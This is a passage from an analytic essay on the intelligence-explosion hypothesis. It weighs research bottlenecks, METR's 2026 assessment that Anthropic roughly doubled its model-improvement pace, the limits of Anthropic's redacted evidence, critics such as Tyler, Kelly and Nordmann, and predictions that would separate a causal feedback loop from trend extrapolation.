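Thorstad's point about bottlenecks in computation applies to research too. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can run at most ten times as fast. Critics usually name research "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, as the part that will stay human the longest. *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI research depends heavily on looking through data and following hunches, whereas AI systems are becoming good at rapid trial and error towards a narrow, measurable goal. When its author's team developed the Tülu 3 model, a small set of artificial training examples for following instructions unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics and reasoning, a result nobody could have reached by working steadily towards a target.

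The example is less damaging than it looks. A workforce that runs many more trials will also get more lucky results, although it has to recognise them. More importantly, the share of tasks that only people can do may shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets a given amount of computing power do more research, and greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. If that share falls from a tenth to a twentieth, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times. With enough progress on capability, the share keeps falling, and the need for people may never stop the loop. A company that only made its existing AI systems more efficient would soon be held back by the tasks that need people. The model does not cover shortages of compute, so it describes the loop when people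 are the only scarce resource.

Uneven automation could also produce a short burst of progress that looks like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts that each use half of the computing power. If AI systems are good at improving only one part, they can at best eliminate its use of computing power, which doubles overall efficiency, and then progress stops. Some components are already close to their limits. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its theoretical speed can at most double its speed on the same chip.

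They think acceleration would probably come first in work where a computer can check the results, such as software and mathematics. It might remain there for some time, because AI systems could sustain a loop of improving algorithms without being good at anything else. The software loop could then run at full speed while the rest of the economy changed much less.

### Copies that think alike

Critics doubt that a thousand copies of one AI system would contribute a thousand times as much as one copy, just as running a chatbot five times on the same question does not produce ideas that are five times as good. Unlike human researchers, who differ in training, background and temperament, the copies share the same knowledge and blind spots.

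Supporters answer with a thought experiment in which a company duplicates its most talented researcher instead of hiring. The copies would start out identical, but they could study different subjects and work on separate problems, so they would not simply repeat one another. A company that hires also faces diminishing returns, because it takes the best candidates first and later has to accept weaker ones. This reply is convincing for the first few copies, but less so for a company staffed only by copies, because no colleague would notice the mistakes that this one person always makes.

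*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives a formal version of the worry. In its model, researchers make discoveries by combining existing ideas, and combinations of very different ideas bring the largest advances. AI makes ideas easier to combine and increases the amount of research, but it also leads researchers to choose ideas that are closer together. Up to a certain level of automation, the gains outweigh this narrowing and knowledge grows faster. In some simulations, automation beyond that level slows growth. The turning point depends on assumed values, so the result shows that too much similar research could be harmful but doesn't show that AI systems are near that point. Companies could counter the effect by training their AI researchers on different data or using models from several developers.

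In the research-effort model, copies that think alike mean a lower *λ*. The historical estimates of *r* already include duplication among human researchers, so the objection matters only to the extent that AI systems duplicate one another's work more than people do. In the chip example there is room for much more duplication. With *β* at 0.2, the loop accelerates as long as *λ* stays above 0.2, so doubling the number of AI researchers has to raise the growth rate by only 15 per cent. Software does not have this room because its *r* is only about 1.

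## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

Because *r* for software is so close to the threshold, much depends on how far AI systems already speed up the work of AI companies. Reports on this often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that AI systems do a large share of the research work, that their help makes a company's models improve faster than before, and that the pace keeps rising by itself because each better model speeds up the development of the next. A company could hand most of its programming to AI systems without improving its models any faster, if something other than programming was limiting its progress. It could also double its pace once and then stay at the new rate, which would not be an intelligence explosion.

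### The share of the work

There is plenty of evidence that AI systems do much of the work of AI research, but nearly all of it comes from the companies that build them. By mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and research tools, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

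An increase in code doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in research. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. An independent study from March 2026, listed in METR's *Notes*, found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of a well-known coding benchmark.

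In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which rates its research and development tasks by Claude's role. The categories include collaborating with people, leading the work under human supervision, and completing it autonomously. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index depends on how they interpret "leading". Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks but completed none autonomously.

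OpenAI instead defines its milestone by the length of the task. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. By March 2028 it aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. The intern claim can be true even though, in OpenAI's own records, agents succeeded without help on only 86 per cent of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. The milestone allows for human help, and an intern who needs correcting several times a day can still finish a project that takes several days.

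None of these measures gives the speed of research. Suppose a researcher spends a third of the week programming, and an AI system does four-fifths of that programming instantly and without errors. The researcher saves 27 per cent of the week and can do about 1.4 times as much work. AI could write 80 per cent of the code at a company that was only slightly faster than before, or at one that was several times faster because its researchers had found better uses for their time.

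### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would stop it.

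Anthropic gave METR data that no outside group had seen, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in training, the computing power used for each kind of training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of who had contributed to which advances. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration met METR's team often and did some of the analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and Anthropic refused a small number of its requests for data.

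NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its data while preparing for its stock market debut. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, gave a motive in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He also distinguished this review from the work of the outside evaluators whom Anthropic later promised to embed in its offices.

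They agree about money. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. METR used them mostly to analyse the data. Its dependence on access is probably more important, because it cannot do studies like this one unless companies keep granting that access.

### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project agreed, but some did not, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

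This estimate is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, or roughly two years of earlier progress in one. The next table compares this result with the other estimates.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
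| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |

Every figure in the table is above one, so the existence of a speedup is better established than its size. At the low end of the range it would hardly be noticeable, since a factor of 1.1 means that a year brings about 13 months of progress at the earlier pace. A factor of 2.9 would bring almost three years of progress.

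METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026, and they affect the result considerably. The blogger thezvi, who takes the acceleration very seriously, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. This fits the public ECI, which has climbed steadily since 2024. Outsiders therefore cannot yet reproduce the strongest part of the finding, but they will be able to check much of it if Anthropic releases the models.

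METR offers two possible explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the recent climb look steeper than it was, which would favour a figure nearer 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including their models would distort the comparison and a figure nearer 1.9 would be better. METR also suspects that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to a normal pace.

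The index is also limited by the type of task it uses. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it relies on tasks that a program or another language model can grade, and that the improvement may be smaller on "messy" work that is hard to define. METR's time horizon has the same weakness. The problem is more serious for the index than it first appears, because developers train models by rewarding success that a computer can check, so models should improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. METR also mentions the opposite error, in which growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in what models could do in practice.

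### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this would mean AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast as in the earlier period. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Part of the argument is that growth in computing power for training, the usual reason models improve, did not speed up. METR is confident of this, which removes the most obvious rival explanation but leaves others, such as a larger staff or a few unusually good ideas. A run of good ideas is hard to rule out with evidence from one year at one company.

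Staff reports point the same way but are hard to use as evidence. The Indian Express reported that, in informal Slack polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

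Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April about an earlier and smaller claim, shows how much these numbers would imply if taken literally. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether in exchange for having its technical employees work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely.

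There is also an argument from code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, takes Anthropic's eightfold increase and asks what it implies for a researcher's total output. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and finds that all the standard economic models he considers give a gain of more than two from coding agents alone. A simple illustration shows how eight can become two. Suppose a researcher's output is

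output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

where *s* is the weight of coding in research. With other work unchanged, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s. That is 2 if *s* is a third, 2.8 if it is a half and 1.7 if it is a quarter. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and the assumption about quality is the easiest to doubt. If half of all the code written now is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and with *s* at a third the gain falls to 1.6.

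A company's research pace depends on computing power for experiments as well as on how much its researchers gain from AI. If labour and computing power carry equal weight and their elasticity of substitution is 1 (σ = 1), the pace rises with the square root of the researchers' gain. Doubling the pace would take a fourfold gain, and METR's figure of 1.8 would take a little over threefold. Kwa's figure of just over two would make the company about 1.4 times as fast, while the twelvefold gain from the Slack polls would make it about 3.5 times as fast, above the top of METR's range. Either the employees overestimate their gains, as METR suspects, or a shortage of computing power holds the company back more than this formula allows.

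Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. McCandlish understood METR to have found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If the estimates are roughly right, a company has nearly doubled its pace with people still in charge of every project. METR had warned in May that Anthropic's risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration well before AI systems could do the whole job.

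### The redactions

The terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic limit how far readers can check METR's reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its highest-level conclusions freely, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say which findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

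Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and that a public account of what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it, which would make the risks worse. The argument is consistent, but it has the awkward implication that developers have more reason to withhold evidence of an acceleration when that evidence is stronger.

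METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It says much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. The redactions weaken the guess of 80 per cent and the judgement about bottlenecks more than they weaken the figure of 1.9, which has a published method, an interval and a list of alternatives. The guess and the judgement rest much more on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

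METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because its staff did not expect it. They had thought that diminishing returns and the reliance on growing computing power would make a marked acceleration hard to achieve. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate of a software explosion appeared earlier, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. People who change their minds like this have usually seen something that impressed them. Their change of mind is still weaker support than the evidence itself would be, and the company that supplied the data also decided what to supply.

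### Anthropic's earlier estimates

Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. In its public risk report of August, the company judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The estimate of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card came in September. Both were published before METR's results and before the last of the unreleased models had finished training, so they are poor evidence against a doubling in October.

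The private version of the August report was also less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

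The two organisations also use different comparisons. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's factor as comparing its present pace with the pace it would have without AI. METR compares the present with 2024 and 2025, when AI was already helping a little. If AI had made research 10 per cent faster then, METR's factor of 1.8 from AI would be about 2 by Anthropic's definition. Such small differences can put a figure above or below a round number, even though they hardly affect what is happening at the company.

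The round number matters because Anthropic ties its safety commitments to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. After reading her METR colleagues' report, Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis and a statement of where it stands under that policy.

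### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI greatly speeds up research, the world should eventually make discoveries faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note that Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush published in August, looks for this effect in public records. It counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including inventions and more efficient versions of known algorithms. Cunningham and Rush plotted discoveries over time in as many fields as they could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might become visible. The method does not depend on who gets the credit, because a person who works faster with an AI assistant raises the total just as an autonomous system would.

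Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply* reports a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software security flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, where results are harder to count, and no dramatic acceleration in optimisations. The last result is the most relevant here because making algorithms more efficient is a large part of AI research. It is evidence against a general explosion of discovery in the first half of 2026.

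The note is weaker evidence about what happens inside AI companies, because it relies on public records. Cunningham and Rush acknowledge that companies may be making discoveries they do not disclose, and companies would probably keep methods for training better models secret. AI agents also collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain. The note predates two of the three unreleased models in METR's later assessment. The note's findings about the public record and METR's findings about Anthropic could therefore both be right.

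The pattern across fields matches what critics of the benchmarks would predict. A program can confirm that a security flaw is real by exploiting it, and a computer can check many proofs. Naam expects machines to become superhuman in such fields, where they can practise without limit and learn at once whether they succeeded. He mentions OpenAI's announcement of a machine-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. He does not expect the same soon in work that depends on people or on the physical world. But optimising an algorithm is also easy to check, so ease of checking does not explain the whole pattern.

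### From a faster pace to a rising one

METR's doubling is an average over one year, and very different histories can produce the same average. In the next table, a pace of 1 is the rate of progress before October 2025, and each history adds up to 1.9 years of progress at that rate over the following 12 months.

| History | Pace, October 2025 | Pace, October 2026 | Progress in that year | Progress in the next year, if the pattern holds |
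|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step up | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Steady rise | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Burst that fades to the old pace | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The singularity hypothesis requires something like the steady rise to continue. A single step up would be consistent with AI being a very good tool that gives a company a one-time gain. Uneven automation could produce the burst.

METR reports signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, and lists this among the reasons it may be underestimating the acceleration. It also saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power, for training or for experiments, would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. From this it infers a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived, and it has little confidence in its present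 one. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can check this point least.

AI progress could be accelerating without the acceleration being self-sustaining. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration, but that computing power was still growing. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without new staff or chips. No company has tried to do without them, and none is likely to, so researchers have to use modelling to estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

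Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of other technologies and eventually to improve itself autonomously, but thinks diminishing returns will prevent a runaway unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

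We can translate Naam's figure into the terms of Cunningham and colleagues' condition, although his own calculation may not use the same quantities. With *r* at 1, that condition required research effort to rise roughly ninefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. A loop five times too weak would correspond to a rise of about 1.6-fold over the same range, and a loop ten times too weak to about 1.25-fold. METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic, about 1.8, is slightly above the first of these. The estimate also covers newer models and a different period, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a doubled pace is compatible with a loop several times too weak to sustain itself, so someone can accept METR's result in full and still agree with most of Naam's conclusion.

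Naam's other main argument is that autonomous self-improvement would require an AI system to complete many research tasks in sequence, some of which take people weeks or months, whereas OpenAI's agents reached 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 15 minutes. At that rate, a sequence of ten tasks that all had to succeed would work about one time in nine. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI research could soon proceed without people. It is a weaker objection to further acceleration with people involved, because Anthropic's pace appears to have risen while Claude completed none of its research tasks autonomously. The OpenAI figures also end in July, before two of the models behind METR's estimate had finished training.

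Even a real acceleration in the totals need not come from feedback. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. A chart of the best AI models could bend upwards for a similar reason, if a company whose models had long been improving faster than the others' took the lead.

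Some commentators nevertheless extend the recent trends to full automation. Todd found that if the trend in Anthropic's index continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. These forecasts extrapolate the share of work that machines do. When Todd extended the index, it had risen from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, which is too short a period to show whether the remaining tasks are as easy to hand over as the first. The index also depends on how Anthropic's models classify the work, and it had not yet recorded any case of Claude moving from leading a task under supervision to completing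 it alone.

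## Does the hypothesis predict anything that the trends do not?

Todd and thezvi forecast the automation of research by extending a trend line, which requires no theory of self-improvement. This is the starting point of the deflationary critique, the objection that the singularity hypothesis predicts nothing beyond the continuation of existing trends. Critics may agree that machines will outthink people and do most of the work on their own successors, but they see both developments as part of the growth that people already measure. On their view, "the singularity" is a grand name for the continuation of that growth.

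### Machines already help to design machines

The essayist Tim Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, argues that the explosion Good predicted began long ago. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and programs already translate programmers' code into machine instructions, find errors in it and test it. Machines take over such tasks one at a time, so they will not take over the whole job on a single day. Tyler also argues that the explosion can have started even if individual people are no cleverer than before, because networks of people and computers design today's machines, and those networks keep improving.

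In a later talk, *Against The Singularity*, Tyler uses the same point against the halving sum. The sum attributes the initial two-year doubling time to human researchers, then adds computers as if they had not already been contributing. But designing chips takes an enormous amount of computing, so the two-year figure already includes a large contribution from machines. Tyler adds that progress depends on experiments as well as thought, and that robots' abilities are not doubling every two years.

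The history of Moore's law strengthens this argument. Chip designers used ever faster computers for half a century, yet chip density grew at a steady rate. The industry needed those computers and 18 times as many researchers just to maintain that rate. On this view, recruiting AI for research adds another input that will keep the trend going, as earlier ones did, but not accelerate it. Supporters of the hypothesis cannot easily dismiss this argument, because their own research-effort model implies that progress slows unless effort keeps growing.

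Tyler establishes that the handover from people to machines has no starting date, but not that the pace of research stays the same during it. The work left to people caps that pace. Raising the machines' share of the work from 50 to 60 per cent lifts the cap from 2 to 2.5 times the original pace, whereas raising it from 80 to 90 per cent lifts it from 5 to 10 times. Because equal steps in automation have larger and larger effects, a gradual handover could still bring a sharp change of pace near its end. Earlier design tools left people with the tasks that limited progress, which may be why they never produced such a change.

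Tyler's own evidence also only loosely supports the idea of one continuous explosion. He points to the growth of the largest brains since the Cambrian period, and to companies and people made cleverer by networks. Both may have grown exponentially, but brains took millions of years to grow as much as computers do in a few. If the growth rate rose sharply between one stage and the next, it could do so again.

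### Every date looks like the eve of the break

The technology writer Kevin Kelly reaches a similar conclusion from the shape of the curve. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, he argues that the singularity is an illusion that appears whenever someone looks back along exponential growth. On a chart with a linear scale, the curve seems to shoot up at its right-hand edge. If the chart is extended by ten years, the steep part moves ten years later, and the part that used to look steep looks flat. Kelly reposted the essay after twenty years because he thought the illusion had persisted.

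If a quantity doubles every two years, about 97 per cent of its growth up to any given year took place in the preceding ten years. Observers in 1980, 2000 and 2020 would each have found that nearly all the growth was recent. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was about to happen. Kevin Drum, a journalist, extended the chart to his own day and found that it showed the singularity happening immediately.

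Tyler makes the same point in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, where he writes that no part of an exponential curve differs much from any other. He expects that nobody will ever look back and date the singularity. He thinks Kurzweil's forecast that technology will irreversibly transform human life has already come true and will probably come true again, and he calls this growth rather than a singularity.

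Kelly's argument is decisive against an exponential curve but fails against a hyperbolic one, because a hyperbola has a special date on which observers at different times should agree. By von Foerster's account, for example, forecasters centuries apart would have arrived at roughly the same year for his population curve. The forecast failed, but its date had not kept moving later. Kelly's argument therefore suggests checking any predicted singularity by asking whether forecasters using older data would have given the same date or an earlier one.

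Kelly also doubts the proposed cause of the singularity, and curve-fitting cannot settle that doubt. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant, yet it cannot make a mind better than its own. Like Walsh, Kelly points out that people only assume their own minds are good enough to start a chain of ever better ones.

### Has progress accelerated at all?

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) disputes the trend itself. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less progress than she did, apart from information technology and reproductive medicine. He attributes the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to capitalism and the division of labour, which he does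 not equate with technical progress.

Even if progress had accelerated, Nordmann argues, the line leading to the singularity would be a "simple-minded extrapolation". A person could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface in 2002, and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts extended this line and expected such communication to be as fast as speech by 2020, but they left out the intense concentration that users needed for every bit. Nordmann also explains that Moore's law held for so long because chip makers adopted it as their road map and spent heavily on research to keep up with it. Other fields have no such plan, so he sees no reason to expect the same curve in them.

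His comparison of generations is weak evidence because it depends on which inventions he counts. One reader of the article tried to confirm it from his own life and ended with a very long list of changes. The reader also raised a stronger objection, that a history of accelerating technology is only supporting evidence and the real question is whether anyone can build an AI system that improves itself.

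Nordmann's examples are better than his history, but they support the deflationary critique less than they seem to. In each, he finds the error by looking at what drives the curve, such as the user's concentration or the industry's spending. If nobody should extend a curve without knowing its cause, then predicting that existing trends will continue is as naive as predicting a singularity. Nordmann also doubts that the acceleration ever happened, whereas Tyler thinks exponential growth is real and will continue.

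### Literal, metaphorical or meaningless

In 2023 a philosophy journal published the critique in the form of a trilemma. The idea of a technological singularity is either literal, metaphorical or nonsensical, and each option is bad for its supporters:

- If it is literal, it is a mathematical artefact, which appears in equations and probably never in nature.
- If it is metaphorical, it amounts to a forecast of continued acceleration, and the data support other forecasts equally well.
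- If it is nonsensical, nobody can test it, and claims that it is near have no meaning.

The argument recommends dropping the concept altogether, while allowing that superhuman machines might still arrive.

The trilemma's case against a literal singularity uses the analogy of water going down a drain. In a simple model, the water's speed is *c*/*r*, where *r* is the distance from the centre and *c* is a constant. The formula gives infinite speed at the centre, which is impossible, so the model must have left something out. This correctly rules out any version of the hypothesis that predicts infinite progress. But the formula works well farther from the centre, where water does move about ten times as fast at a tenth of the distance. Chalmers defends a singularity of this kind, in which machines go far beyond the human level in a short time and then meet physical limits. The trilemma requires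 him to choose between the literal and metaphorical senses, but he can reject that choice because the claim that "growth will be hyperbolic over this range" is not a metaphor and does not imply infinite growth.

The metaphorical option is a better objection. Supporters who mean only that technology will transform life within decades usually argue from charts of exponential growth, but an S-curve can fit the same points. The trilemma also includes Modis's argument that technology should follow S-curves because natural growth does, and the work of the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev. The blow-up dates of several historical curves all fall between 2027 and 2029, and Korotayev interprets them as the time when change will start to slow.

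The first part of this is right, and it applies to the S-curve as well. If the data fit both curves equally well, they are no reason to prefer the one that levels off. An appeal to nature does not settle the matter either. A species' population stops growing when it fills its habitat, but applying this to AI research requires identifying what corresponds to the habitat and how full it is. The trilemma also assumes that extrapolation is the only influential argument for the metaphorical sense. Good's argument about machine designers is at least as influential, and the trilemma places it under the literal sense, although Good made no claim about infinity.

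The last option, that the concept is nonsense, would not follow even if the concept were untestable. The argument uses Karl Popper's test of falsifiability, but Popper meant the test to separate science from other kinds of thought, and held that an untestable claim can be meaningful. Some talk of the singularity is untestable, for instance when a writer names no quantity, date or cause. But Vinge's version of the hypothesis was testable, since he described what people would see if it were false.

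### What a cause adds to a curve

Supporters can give all of these critics the same answer. A curve fitted to past data contains no information about when it will stop holding, but a hypothesis about causes specifies the conditions under which a trend will continue, break or bend.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, starts from two trends in economic growth. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, whereas the growth of world output has accelerated over the last 10,000 years. Extending the first trend gives steady growth, and extending the second gives explosive growth. The trends alone don't determine which one to extend. Davidson explains both with a feedback loop between population and technology, which sped growth up until richer people began to have fewer children. The theory also implies that the acceleration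 could resume if AI systems restored the loop, a conditional forecast that extending either trend would not provide.

A causal statement of the singularity hypothesis has the same form. The post *Rebooting the Singularity* introduces a paper that Davidson and a co-author wrote to answer recent philosophical critics. They define the hypothesis as the claim that rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This definition names a cause and an effect, but "contribute" is too weak. Tyler would rightly say that computers met that condition decades ago. The claim needs a contribution large enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, which is what the feedback strength *r* measures.

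### Three predictions that differ

With that addition, the hypothesis makes at least three predictions that nobody could obtain by extending a curve.

The first prediction is that doubling times will keep shrinking, even if staff and computing power grow no faster than before. Because the result depends on the scale used, the test needs a quantity with a natural unit, such as the computing power required to train a model of a given capability. If AI systems came to do most AI research and the doubling time of software efficiency stayed the same or lengthened over several years, the prediction would be false. A shorter doubling time would not prove the hypothesis, because a company can also speed up by hiring faster, and a very good tool could cause a single fall.

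The second prediction is that progress will continue if human hiring stops. Extrapolating the trend cannot predict the effect of such a halt, because hiring does not appear in the curve. The research-effort model can, and the predicted effect depends on the industry. In the chip example, freezing research effort lowers the growth rate of density only from 35 to about 33 per cent in the first year, so the effect would be hard to see. Software progress would slow much sooner. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year, *r* is 1, and researchers do not duplicate one another's work (*λ* = 1). With effort frozen, efficiency would rise 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

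A company whose AI systems did most of its research could therefore test the hypothesis by adding no staff and no chips. If its progress slowed along this path, improvements in its AI researchers would be adding nothing, and the prediction would be false. If efficiency kept tripling, better AI researchers would be making up for the staff it had not hired. No company would choose to do this, but a funding crisis or a chip shortage might force one to. Stopping only hiring would be a weaker test, because more chips could sustain progress without better AI researchers.

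The third prediction is that companies and fields that hand over more of their research to AI should speed up more, and should do so after the handover. The prediction fails if companies that have automated most of their research improve no faster than comparable ones that have automated little, or if the speed-up regularly comes before the handover. So far the order of events is unclear. METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025, but by Anthropic's own index Claude still led less than 1 per cent of the research in February 2026. A supporter can answer that Claude was already assisting with far more than it led. That may be true, but someone could easily rescue the prediction by changing the measure afterwards, so supporters have to fix the measure of AI's share of research, and the expected delay, in advance.

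These predictions go beyond the trends, even though economists can derive them from ordinary growth models. A critic might reply that this leaves nothing singular about them, but that is a different objection from the claim that the hypothesis predicts nothing beyond the trends.

### Why early data cannot decide

Watching whether the curve bends, without examining the causes, takes a long time, and the table shows why. All three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year. One follows an exponential curve (compounded continuously), one a hyperbola with *p* = 2, and one an S-curve with a ceiling of 10.

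| Years | Exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve | Hyperbola compared with exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 2 per cent higher |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 21 per cent higher |
| 7 | 2.01 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 66 per cent higher |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.32 | 4 times as high |
| 10 | 2.72 | Infinite | 2.52 | |

After two years the values of these quantities differ by only about 2 per cent, though they go on to grow very differently. The S-curve is even harder to recognise, because it is only 6 per cent below the exponential after nine years, even though it can never exceed 10.

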